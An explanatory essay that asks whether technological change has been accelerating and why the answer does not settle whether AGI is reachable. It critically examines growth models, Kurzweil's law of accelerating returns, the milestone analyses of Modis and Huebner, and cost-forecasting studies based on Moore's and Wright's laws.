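# Whether technological change has been accelerating, and why the answer does not settle whether artificial general intelligence is reachable

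## What does it mean to say that technological change is accelerating?

Writers on the future of technology often claim both that technological change is accelerating and that people can build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Acceleration means that each decade brings more technological change than the decade before. AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Many readers think AGI depends on acceleration, so they conclude that AGI is a fantasy if invention is slowing down and must be close if invention is speeding up.

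The claim that technological change is accelerating was at first separate from predictions about machine intelligence. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation with him about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Such progress seemed to lead towards a "singularity", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The remark does not mention thinking machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how, starting in 1974, he estimated the computing power of the brain, then extended the falling price of computing to the year when a machine that powerful would be affordable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) joined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that acceleration was the central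 feature of the century and was about to produce minds greater than human ones. He added that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking only of normal progress.

### The shapes that growth can take

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, notes that people have used the word "singularity" for exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth. These curves have different consequences. In the formulas below, y is the growing quantity and t is time.

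Linear growth, y = a + bt, adds the same amount b to the starting level a in every period. Exponential growth, y = a·e^(gt), multiplies the level by the same factor in every period, where g is the growth rate. Its doubling time is about 0.69/g, which is constant because g is constant. In faster-than-exponential growth, g itself rises, so doubling times shorten. One example is hyperbolic growth, y = C/(T − t), which reaches infinity at the finite date T. An S-curve, y = K/(1 + c·e^(−kt)), starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling K. It slows because growth at each moment is proportional to the current level multiplied by the distance left to the ceiling.

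The table starts every curve at 1.

| Growth | Formula | t = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster than exponential | 2^(t²/4) | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 4.8 | 16 | 76 | 512 |
| Hyperbolic | 6/(6 − t) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite |
| S-curve, ceiling 16 | 16/(1 + 15·2^(−t)) | 1 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 10.9 | 13.0 |

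Early data can be very misleading about which curve growth is following. At t = 1 the S-curve is at 1.9 and the exponential is at 2, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide, but by t = 6 the exponential is about five times higher. The hyperbola stays below even the straight line until t = 5, then becomes infinite at t = 6. Its first doubling takes 3 periods, its second 1.5, and its third 0.75.

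A single equation produces most of these shapes. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews growth models in which knowledge X grows at the speed X′ = gX^φ. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people produce more. Growth is linear when φ = 0, because existing knowledge doesn't help, and exponential when φ = 1. Between those values, the amount added per unit of time keeps rising while the percentage growth rate falls, as with the distance a dropped stone has fallen. When φ is above 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbola in the table is the case φ = 2.

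Small differences in φ greatly change what the model predicts. With φ = 1, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period will keep doubling forever without becoming infinite. With the same g, it becomes infinite after about 144 periods if φ is 1.01, and after about 14 if φ is 1.1. No historical record of technology is good enough to measure φ that finely. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, believe anything will become infinite, and he treats the infinity as a sign that the model no longer applies and that some factor it omits will take over. A hyperbolic curve can therefore describe the past well but be useless near the date at which it becomes infinite.

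### Why "exponential" and "accelerating" are different claims

Suppose output per person starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year. The first year adds 2. After 35 years, output per person has reached 200 and the next year adds 4. After a century, it has reached 724 and the next year adds more than 14. The amount added each year keeps increasing, even though the growth rate stays at 2%.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates that output per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, and finds "no sign that growth is speeding up". An economist would call that exponential growth without acceleration. Someone looking at a chart in dollars might well call it accelerating, because the line bends upwards. Both descriptions are accurate, but an argument that switches between them without saying so is misleading.

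Exponential growth can also be fast or slow. A reader on the economics site Econlib (2005) pointed out that growth is exponential whether it is 1%, 3% or 10% a year. Growth of 0.01% a year is exponential too, although doubling at that rate takes almost seven thousand years. A technology improves exponentially if its percentage growth rate stays constant, but it accelerates in the stronger sense only if that rate rises.

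### The problem of scale

The discussion so far has taken the quantity y as given, but nobody has such a quantity for technology as a whole. Engineers can count the transistors on a chip or measure a train's speed. Combining a faster chip and a better vaccine into one measure, however, requires choosing how much weight to give each, and no natural fact determines that choice.

Even when a quantity has a clear unit, whether its growth is accelerating can depend on the scale. Researchers often measure AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. If this length is one hour today and doubles every four months, it will be 8 hours after one year, 64 hours after two, and 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, after three. The yearly gains are 7, 56 and 448 hours, so growth measured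 in hours is accelerating. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the time horizon gains three doublings every year, so its growth is a straight line.

Published papers analyse progress on both logarithmic and linear scales. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the logarithm of the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so steady doubling counts as constant progress and only a shortening of the doubling time counts as acceleration. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's horizons without taking logarithms and places recent progress on the curve's nearly straight middle stretch. The fitting method minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, so a one-hour error counts the same for an early model as for a recent one, and the short horizons of early models hardly affect the result.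 The dataset is also small, and the paper fits the curve to all of it, leaving no data for a test.

This disagreement is partly about whether to call steady doubling "acceleration", which is a matter of convention, and partly about facts, such as whether the horizon will double again in the next four months. Plotting the horizon on a logarithmic scale instead of in hours can turn a curve into a straight line, but it doesn't change whether the horizon will double or what a system is forecast to be able to do next year.

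A further question is which scale, if any, measures how capable a system is. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that describing the size of an improvement requires an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of "better", as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter", and that AI capability has no such scale. He points to two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that one version change would be a greater advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the same change is about 1.3.

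Percentage growth also requires a scale with a true zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI benchmarks on one scale so that people can compare models from different years. According to Lewis, the index first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later, after Epoch reset the scale, a score of 150. Percentage growth in such an index is meaningless, because moving the zero changes every percentage. Resetting the scale does not change the order of the models, and for some purposes the order is enough. Hours are also the right unit for some purposes, such as those of an employer who pays by the hour. But anyone who says that AI, or technology, is accelerating should state which quantity they mean and the scale on which it is measured.

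### What is supposed to be accelerating

Three different things go by the name of technological acceleration, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The performance or price of a single technology is the easiest thing to measure. In Moravec's 1974 chart, a transistor cost $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. The price fell a hundredfold in each decade, halving about every year and a half. This is an exponential trend with no acceleration in percentage terms. When Moravec updated his figures for computing costs in the 1990s, he found that they were falling faster than before, which is acceleration in the stronger sense. Neither finding measures progress in other technologies, such as aircraft or antibiotics.

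Other writers mean the rate at which new inventions appear, but the measured rate depends on what they count. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, a proposed regularity in the history of science that the total number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of investment in research. If investment rose exponentially, first-rate findings would then appear at a constant pace, while second-rate findings might grow in step with investment. A historian could therefore find acceleration by counting all publications but none by counting only the major discoveries in the same archive.

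A claim of acceleration can also be about technology's effect on the economy or on daily life. In the same Econlib discussion, a commenter signing as Barkley Rosser argued that doubling the rate of innovation need not double the rate of productivity improvement if research has decreasing returns. The commenter added that patents had multiplied for decades while productivity growth had changed only a little from one decade to the next. A blog comment is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but the logic doesn't depend on it. The number of inventions per year can rise while output grows at a steady rate if each invention contributes less.

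The pace of daily life can change independently of technology. In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, the sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes faster technical processes from the rate of social change (how often people switch jobs, homes or partners) and from the pace of life, and finds no direct logical or causal connection between them. Other things equal, faster machines should leave people with more free time. But Rosa cites a 1975 American time-use study of 2,406 people in which dishwasher owners spent a minute more at home each day than people without such appliances, and owners of laundry machines spent four minutes more. He attributes this to households using the time saved to do more. Appliance owners may differ from other people in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the machines caused the extra minutes. It does make it hard to infer how fast technology is changing from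 how rushed people feel.

Popular arguments switch quickly between these meanings. In Edge's *The Singularity*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who proposes a general law of accelerating returns, says that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade. Within a few sentences he illustrates this with the growth of computation. But the claim about paradigm shifts concerns how often fundamental inventions occur, and the growth of computation concerns one family of devices, so a person could accept the trend in computation and have no view on paradigm shifts.

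### Possible, reachable, and reached by a certain date

AGI is possible in principle if no law of physics or logic rules it out. It is reachable if people could carry out some finite course of research and engineering that would produce it, however long that took. Something can be possible in principle without being reachable. For example, trying every key would in principle open a message encrypted with a modern 256-bit key, but nobody could ever finish trying them. A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2035 also makes a claim about speed. If the forecast is right, AGI is reachable, and if AGI is reachable, it is possible in principle. The reverse implications do not hold, so a failed forecast would not show that AGI is unreachable.

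Vinge separated the question of when the singularity might come from whether it could come at all, and did so better than many of his readers have. He defined it by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a higher threshold than AGI, and allowed that computer networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology might get there before a stand-alone machine did. He based his dates largely on the trend in computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In discussing whether it could happen, he mentioned Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds. He also considered that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers assumed, which could leave the hardware of 1993 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s because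 people could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and the singularity might never come.

Moravec repeatedly revised his forecasts of when a machine could match the human brain. In 1974 he put the brain at about a trillion operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. By the end of the decade he expected it to take some twenty years, even with the level of effort that went into the weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he raised the estimate to 10 trillion and expected a $10,000 computer of that power by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 100 trillion, and could keep a date of about 2030 only because computing costs had begun to fall faster. His method assumes, as he states in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), that AI performance tends to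 improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. If that assumption is wrong, the dates are wrong, but AGI may be just as reachable.

A person can believe that human-level AI is reachable without relying on any growth curve, as Moravec's adviser John McCarthy did. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held in the early 1970s that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. His view offered no way to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

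### Three schools of thought about the singularity

People have used the word "singularity" in ways that blur most of these distinctions. Sandberg lists nine meanings, including one that is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning, the midpoint of an S-curve, where change stops speeding up and begins to slow. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted views of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

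Yudkowsky named Kurzweil as an advocate of the school he called Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. The Event Horizon school, which he associated with Vinge, makes the core claim that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky himself belonged to the Intelligence Explosion school, which he traced to the statistician I. J. Good. Its core claim is that improved minds will design further improvements to minds,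 creating a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process surges to superintelligence, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

Yudkowsky called the schools logically distinct. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast would contradict both the strong Event Horizon claim that no such description is possible and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim that progress after that point would outpace the old curve.

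Accelerating Change and the intelligence explosion also differ in the order of cause and effect. In Accelerating Change, a long history of ever faster technology leads up to AI. In an intelligence explosion, AI causes the acceleration, which could follow a century of steady or even slowing progress, as long as people managed to build the AI.

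## What is the case for a general law of acceleration, and how well does it hold up?

Ray Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky linked with the Accelerating Change school, makes the best-known case that technology as a whole is speeding up. He proposed this acceleration as a general law in 1999 and restated it most recently in 2024. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the argument step by step.

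### How the law is supposed to work

The argument is that a single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, has natural limits, so its performance follows an S-curve. As it levels off, engineers turn to another method with higher limits, which follows its own S-curve. Kurzweil calls this switch a paradigm shift. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. Over a long period, a series of these S-curves can look like one smooth exponential.

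But stacked S-curves don't have to add up to an exponential. Suppose each new method improves performance tenfold before it levels off. If a new method takes over every 20 years, the long-run trend is exponential, at about 12% a year. If each method takes a fifth longer to arrive than the last, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If each takes a fifth less time, the waits are 20 years, 16, 12.8 and so on. These add up to 100 years, so growth is hyperbolic and performance would become infinite after a century.

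The law therefore depends on new methods continuing to arrive on time or early, and Kurzweil argues that they will because of feedback. People use the tools from one stage to build the next, as when engineers design new computers on existing ones. They also spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks also sped itself up, through DNA and later through the basic body plans of animals.

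Kurzweil gives a simple mathematical model of this feedback for computing. In it, computing power per dollar is proportional to W, people's knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power. This gives W′ = gW, which is the growth equation from the previous section with φ = 1, so knowledge grows exponentially. To get faster-than-exponential growth, he adds spending on computation, N, which he assumes grows exponentially. The equation becomes W′ = gNW, so the growth rate, gN, also rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential, although Kurzweil's final formula has an exponent that grows only with the square of time.

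All the acceleration in the percentage growth rate comes from N. If spending levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth. The model also assumes that φ is exactly 1 and leaves out the possibility that discoveries become harder to make as people use up the easy ones. Kurzweil argues that an evolutionary process draws on its own growing order and on the variety of its surroundings, and that neither runs out as food does for a growing population of rabbits. He also argues that technology will not approach the physical limits of matter and energy this century. But discoveries could become harder long before technology reached those limits.

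### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every ten years, and he gets the 20,000-year figure by assuming that the overall rate of technical progress doubles just as fast.

The essay doesn't show the sum, but his figures fit a simple method. The rate of progress starts at 1 in 2000 and doubles every decade, and each decade is counted at the rate reached at its end. The first decade therefore counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and so on up to the tenth, which ends at a rate of 1,024. The total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. This method overstates progress, because the rate is lower until the end of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years.

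Kurzweil's other figures can be checked the same way. The essay predicts a century of progress in 25 calendar years. In a public talk, *Kurzweil's Law*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted 10,000 years of progress in the next 90 years.

| Period | Each decade at its closing rate | Smooth doubling | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th century | 20 years | 14 years | 25 years |
| 25 years from 2000 | 100 years | 67 years | 100 years |
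| 90 years from 2000 | 10,220 years | 7,400 years | 10,000 years |
| 21st century | 20,460 years | 14,800 years | 20,000 years |

The three forecasts match the results of the closing-rate method almost exactly. His figure for the 20th century is higher than either method gives, which would make sense if the rate had doubled more slowly in earlier decades.

The choice of method matters much less than the doubling time. If the rate doubled every 20 years instead of every 10, the smooth total for the century would fall from 14,800 years to about 900. The sum assumes the doubling, so it can't be evidence for it. A ten-year doubling time also can't extend far into the past. If the rate had doubled every decade since 1800, the whole 19th century would have produced only as much progress as about five days at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil avoids this absurdity by saying that the acceleration has itself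 been speeding up. The ten-year doubling time then describes only the recent past, and the forecast of 20,000 years assumes that it stays fixed for another century.

The 25 years in which Kurzweil forecast a century of progress are now over. He used the forecast to answer a Nobel laureate who had said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate at the rate of progress at the time, and concluded that the machines would take about 25 calendar years. No such machines are in use in 2026. One late technology is weak evidence about technology as a whole, but the example shows how the law turns a guess about difficulty into an early date.

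### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart of major events from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change in time. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, and Kurzweil interprets this as continual acceleration over billions of years.

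Some of that acceleration must be real, because lost evidence could hardly explain all of it. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's list of major events, widespread stone tools date from 1.7 million years ago and the domestication of fire from 410,000 years ago. Even if archaeologists have lost all trace of 99 out of every 100 comparable inventions from the time between, those inventions would still have come about 13,000 years apart on average, whereas the last 13,000 years include farming, writing, metalworking, the steam engine and the computer.

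The straight line is much weaker evidence, because memory can produce the same shape, for example when a 40-year-old lists the notable events of an ordinary life.

| Event | How long ago | Wait until the next event |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 40 years | 20 years |
| Leaving home | 20 years | 12 years |
| Moving to another city | 8 years | 5 years |
| Changing jobs | 3 years | 2 years |
| Buying a car | 1 year | 8 months |
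| A holiday | 4 months | 3 months |
| A visit to the dentist | 1 month | 3 weeks |
| Dinner with friends | 1 week | 6 days |
| A long phone call | 1 day | – |

On Kurzweil's axes these events also form a nearly straight line, yet the person's life hasn't sped up. The person remembers last week in more detail than the 1990s and would not have listed a dental visit from 20 years ago.

The chart's axes also help produce the pattern. The wait between one event and the next can't be longer than the time since the first, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A point falls a full power of ten below the diagonal only if the wait was at most a tenth of the time since the first event. On a chart that spans nine or ten powers of ten, most points will therefore lie in a narrow band as long as the list includes a few events from each power of ten. Evenly spaced events would form a roughly flat line,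 but people who compile world histories rarely space events evenly, and we can't tell from the chart whether change sped up or recent events are remembered in more detail.

A line at 45 degrees also implies that the wait between events is a fixed fraction of how long ago they happened, so the rate of events grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite on the day someone draws the chart. A historian who listed events in the same way in 1900 would have found the rate becoming infinite in 1900.

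Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He pooled 15 lists, including Sagan's and others from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same trend with more scatter. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but pooling removes only the biases of individual compilers. If they all remember recent centuries in more detail, the combined data will still have that bias.

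The three lists also have too few recent entries to show whether technology changed faster in 1990 than in 1950. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reproduces them along with ten others. The museum's most recent milestone is Columbus's voyage. The *Britannica* list goes straight from the advent of modern humans, 100,000 years ago, to the present. Sagan's list comes from a calendar that compresses the history of the universe into one year, so that one second stands for nearly 500 years. Its last 11 entries are about 500 years apart, and Modis suspects that Sagan was filling each second of the calendar instead of following the spacing of events. Taken literally, that part of the list implies no acceleration in the last 4,800 years.

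### Modis's S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil's using the same kind of data. He collected 302 dates from 13 lists and grouped them into 28 milestones. He wanted to track the growth of complexity, which has no accepted unit, so he derived one from the dates. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, one followed by a 50-year gap adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap. Under this definition, any crowding of dates counts as growth in complexity, so the method has the same selection problem as Kurzweil's chart.

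Modis then fitted two curves to the added complexity, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. In the exponential fit, each wait between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before. The next waits would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and so on, adding up to about 25 years. This curve is therefore hyperbolic in calendar time, with infinitely many milestones arriving by about 2026. Modis considered that absurd and preferred an S-curve, on which change was fastest around 1990 and the next three milestones would arrive in about 2038, 2083 and 2152.

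The infinity is a good reason not to extend the exponential fit indefinitely, but it is not evidence that change had already peaked. The S-curve fit the data better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if that curve is correct, and statisticians would not normally reject a curve at 30%. Modis often had only one date for a milestone from the last hundred years, when change supposedly peaked, and assigned its margin of error arbitrarily. The midpoint of the S-curve fell at milestone 27.89 of 28, so the data covered only its first half. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, sees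 more reason to treat the supposed singularity as a turning point after which change slows over the long term.

Some details in Modis's paper also count against steady acceleration. Between about 800 million and 20 million years ago, major events in the history of life came at roughly even intervals, which is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's claim that every evolutionary process speeds up. Modis also found that complexity grew at a high but fairly constant rate during the 20th century. His last three milestones date from about 1900, 1950 and 1995, so the gaps between them were about 50 and 45 years.

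Nearly two decades later, Modis checked his forecasts in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*. The exponential fit implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. A defender of that fit could propose the smartphone or deep learning, and Modis's method has no rule for deciding whether they qualify. But a forecast of infinitely many milestones by the 2020s fails whichever milestones are chosen.

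The S-curve did better, but not as well as it first seems. Modis's update predicted the next milestone in about 2033 and suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expected the next one in about 2050–2052, so AI came at least eight years early. On the dates in his 2002 paper, the gap between the 1995 milestone and AI was at most 30 years, compared with 45 years between the previous two milestones. So by his own definition, change was still speeding up after its supposed peak in 1990.

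The estimated date of the peak has also moved. The 2025 paper puts it around the present, and Modis (2026) writes that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow. He could still be right that a slowdown is coming, but milestone data have not been enough to date it.

In his 2002 paper, Modis also applied his method to another author's list of 13 events and got a peak in about 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, though also partly luck. The 130-year gap is tiny on the scale of cosmic history, but it matters for whether technology is speeding up now, because it places the peak before the light bulb rather than after the personal computer.

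### Huebner's count of innovations

A much longer list also gives a peak in the 19th century. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) analyses 7,198 events since the Dark Ages, taken from a published chronology of 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, divided the number of events each year by world population. He wanted to know whether this rate of innovation kept rising, as he would expect if technology had no limit, or rose and fell in a bell shape as technology approached one.

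The curve he fitted peaks in 1873. The limit he had in mind was economic. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States, for example, but it would not be worth the cost. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. In 2024, the rate of innovation would fall to the highest level reached in the Dark Ages. As a second test, he divided the number of patents issued to US residents by the US population and found that the ratio peaked in 1916.

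Dividing by population greatly changes Huebner's result. His formula gives about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873 and about 6 in 2000. World population grew from roughly 1.3 billion to 6.1 billion over that period, so the total rises from about 21 events a year to about 36. The total implied by his curve peaks only around 1980, and Huebner acknowledges that the 20th century produced more innovations than the 19th. His rate measures how much an average person contributes, which is relevant to whether invention is getting harder, but the pace of technological change depends on the total.

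In Huebner's model, the accumulated stock of innovations grew by about 0.7% a year between 1453 and 1873, doubling roughly once a century. It stayed close to that exponential until the middle of the 20th century. This steady percentage growth is much slower than Kurzweil's doubling every decade.

The claim that technology has reached 85% of its limit is the weakest part of the paper. The area under a bell curve is finite whatever the data, so fitting one guarantees a limit. The decline Huebner found might be real even if no limit is near, since the rate could level off or recover. He also considered that the limit might lie in the human brain instead of in technology, and named AI among the inventions that might raise the rate again. Nobody can test his forecast for 2024 on the same list, because the book containing the list came out in 2004.

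John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, argued that such counts miss much of modern progress. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports that he accepted Huebner's findings but thought innovation was becoming harder to see. A modern car depends on a lot of computation in its design, supply chain and assembly, and few people would list any of it as an invention. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey, 2005) illustrates another of Smart's objections with the car, which may count as one major innovation even though a Ford Model T and a Toyota Prius contain very different technologies.

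Smart also suggested that inventors' aims had changed. He argued that people who already have enough housing and transport pursue harder-to-count innovations in areas such as entertainment, status and social life. A reader quoted this passage of his review in the forum thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005).

Huebner replied that it makes no difference whether people or machines produce an innovation, and that any innovation historians of technology miss is probably minor. He could also point out that his source covered recent decades generously, listing 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions. But his reply assumes that historians recognise important inventions quickly. A chronicler in 2004 could not know which inventions of the 1990s would matter most by 2050. This would make the recent rate of innovation look too low, whereas people's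 more detailed memory of recent events would make it look too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger in Huebner's list. Smart's argument also has a weakness, because if the most important progress is invisible, no count of inventions could show that progress had slowed.

Smart looked up newer figures than Huebner's and found that patents per head had climbed back to 95% of their early-20th-century peak. He used different official tables, so the two men may not have counted exactly the same patents. The recovery casts doubt on the continuing decline that Huebner's chart suggested, but a patent is a legal claim, and more patents per head need not mean that people are inventing more.

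Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's work, arguing that an arbitrary list of events cannot measure innovation. The objection is reasonable, but it applies at least as strongly to his own milestone chart, which relies on much shorter lists. In Adler's article, Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, suggested tracking particular capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport, the capacity of data channels and the cost of computation. He said some of these had improved exponentially and others had not.

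## Do individual technologies improve exponentially, and do their rates rise?

Drexler's suggestion avoids the hardest problem with milestone lists, which is deciding which inventions were important. Researchers who study technologies one at a time usually track the inflation-adjusted price of a single unit, such as a transistor, a watt of solar capacity or a kilogram of aluminium. They can then check whether the price falls by a steady percentage each year or by a rising one.

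### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law was originally about chips. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, first described it in 1965, and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) gives the usual modern version, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers now also use the name for a general law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage per year:

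y = B·e^(−mt)

Here y is the cost of one unit, t is time in years, B is the starting cost, and m is the rate of improvement. If m is 0.105, the cost falls by 10% a year.

Theodore Wright proposed a different law in 1936, after studying aircraft manufacture. In Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units that producers have ever made:

y = B·x^(−w)

B is now the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly experience lowers cost. Each doubling of cumulative production, x, multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by the same percentage each time. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing.

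The two laws suggest different policies. If cost depends only on time, as in Moore's law, nobody can make it fall faster. If it depends on production, a government could make solar panels cheaper sooner by paying people to buy them early.

It is hard to tell which law is right, because production often grows exponentially too. Cumulative production then doubles at regular intervals, so a cost that falls by a constant percentage per doubling also falls by a constant percentage per year. If cumulative production is x = A·e^(gt), where A is its starting level and g its growth rate, combining the formulas gives w = m/g. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 10% a year while cumulative production grows by 25% a year. Cumulative production doubles about every 3.1 years, and the cost falls by 28% with each doubling, so both laws fit perfectly.

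The two laws give different predictions once production stops growing. At that point in the example, producers have made a total of five times their current annual output. If they keep making the same number each year, that total doubles in 5 years, doubles again in another 10, and doubles a third time in another 20. Wright's law predicts that the cost after those 35 years will be 37% of what it was when growth stopped, and Moore's law predicts 2.5%.

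Wright's law also shows how a technology's rate of improvement could rise. Since w = m/g, m = wg, so costs fall faster each year when production grows faster, even if each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by the same percentage as before.

### How well the laws forecast costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy technologies and computer hardware. They had 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each technology. They used hindcasting, which means picking a past year, fitting a law using only the data available by then, and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. This exposes laws that fit the past well only because they are flexible. One formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the data well but forecast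 so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The two laws performed similarly because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and the measured values of w were close to m/g. A law based only on annual production, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale, did not do much worse, so good forecasts don't show why costs fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

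Nagy and colleagues also found exponential improvement outside computing. The costs of beer and offshore gas pipelines fell exponentially, as those of computer hardware did, but more slowly.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

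log yₜ = log yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Forecasters who use an ordinary trend line assume that cost will return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the shock left the cost, so shocks accumulate and longer forecasts are less reliable. If K is the typical size of a shock and a forecaster estimates the drift from N yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is roughly K²(τ + τ²/N). The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. For a ten-year forecast, using 16 yearly changes instead of 5 reduces the typical error by about a quarter.

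The researchers started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted, provided that the researchers allowed each shock to carry over partly into the following year.

These forecasts also test whether rates of improvement tend to rise. The errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond used more years of data, by about as much as they would if the rates were constant. If rates had changed a lot, older data would have been misleading, and forecasts based on only the last few years would have been more accurate. Rising rates would also have made the forecasts too pessimistic, but Farmer and Lafond could detect no bias in either direction for forecasts of up to 11 years. Over longer periods,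 progress was slightly slower than forecast.

Many of the cost records were only 15 or 20 years long, so the test could have missed a change in rates that took a century. The paper cites long studies of computing that suggest a constant rate may be a good approximation only for periods of about 50 years or less.

A technology can also level off for a while within a longer exponential trend. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that improvement can look like an S-curve over short periods but not over the long run. One of its examples is the equipment that aligns patterns on chips, which seemed to level off in performance and then resumed improving. This supports Kurzweil's idea of successive S-curves, though not his claim that the overall rate keeps rising.

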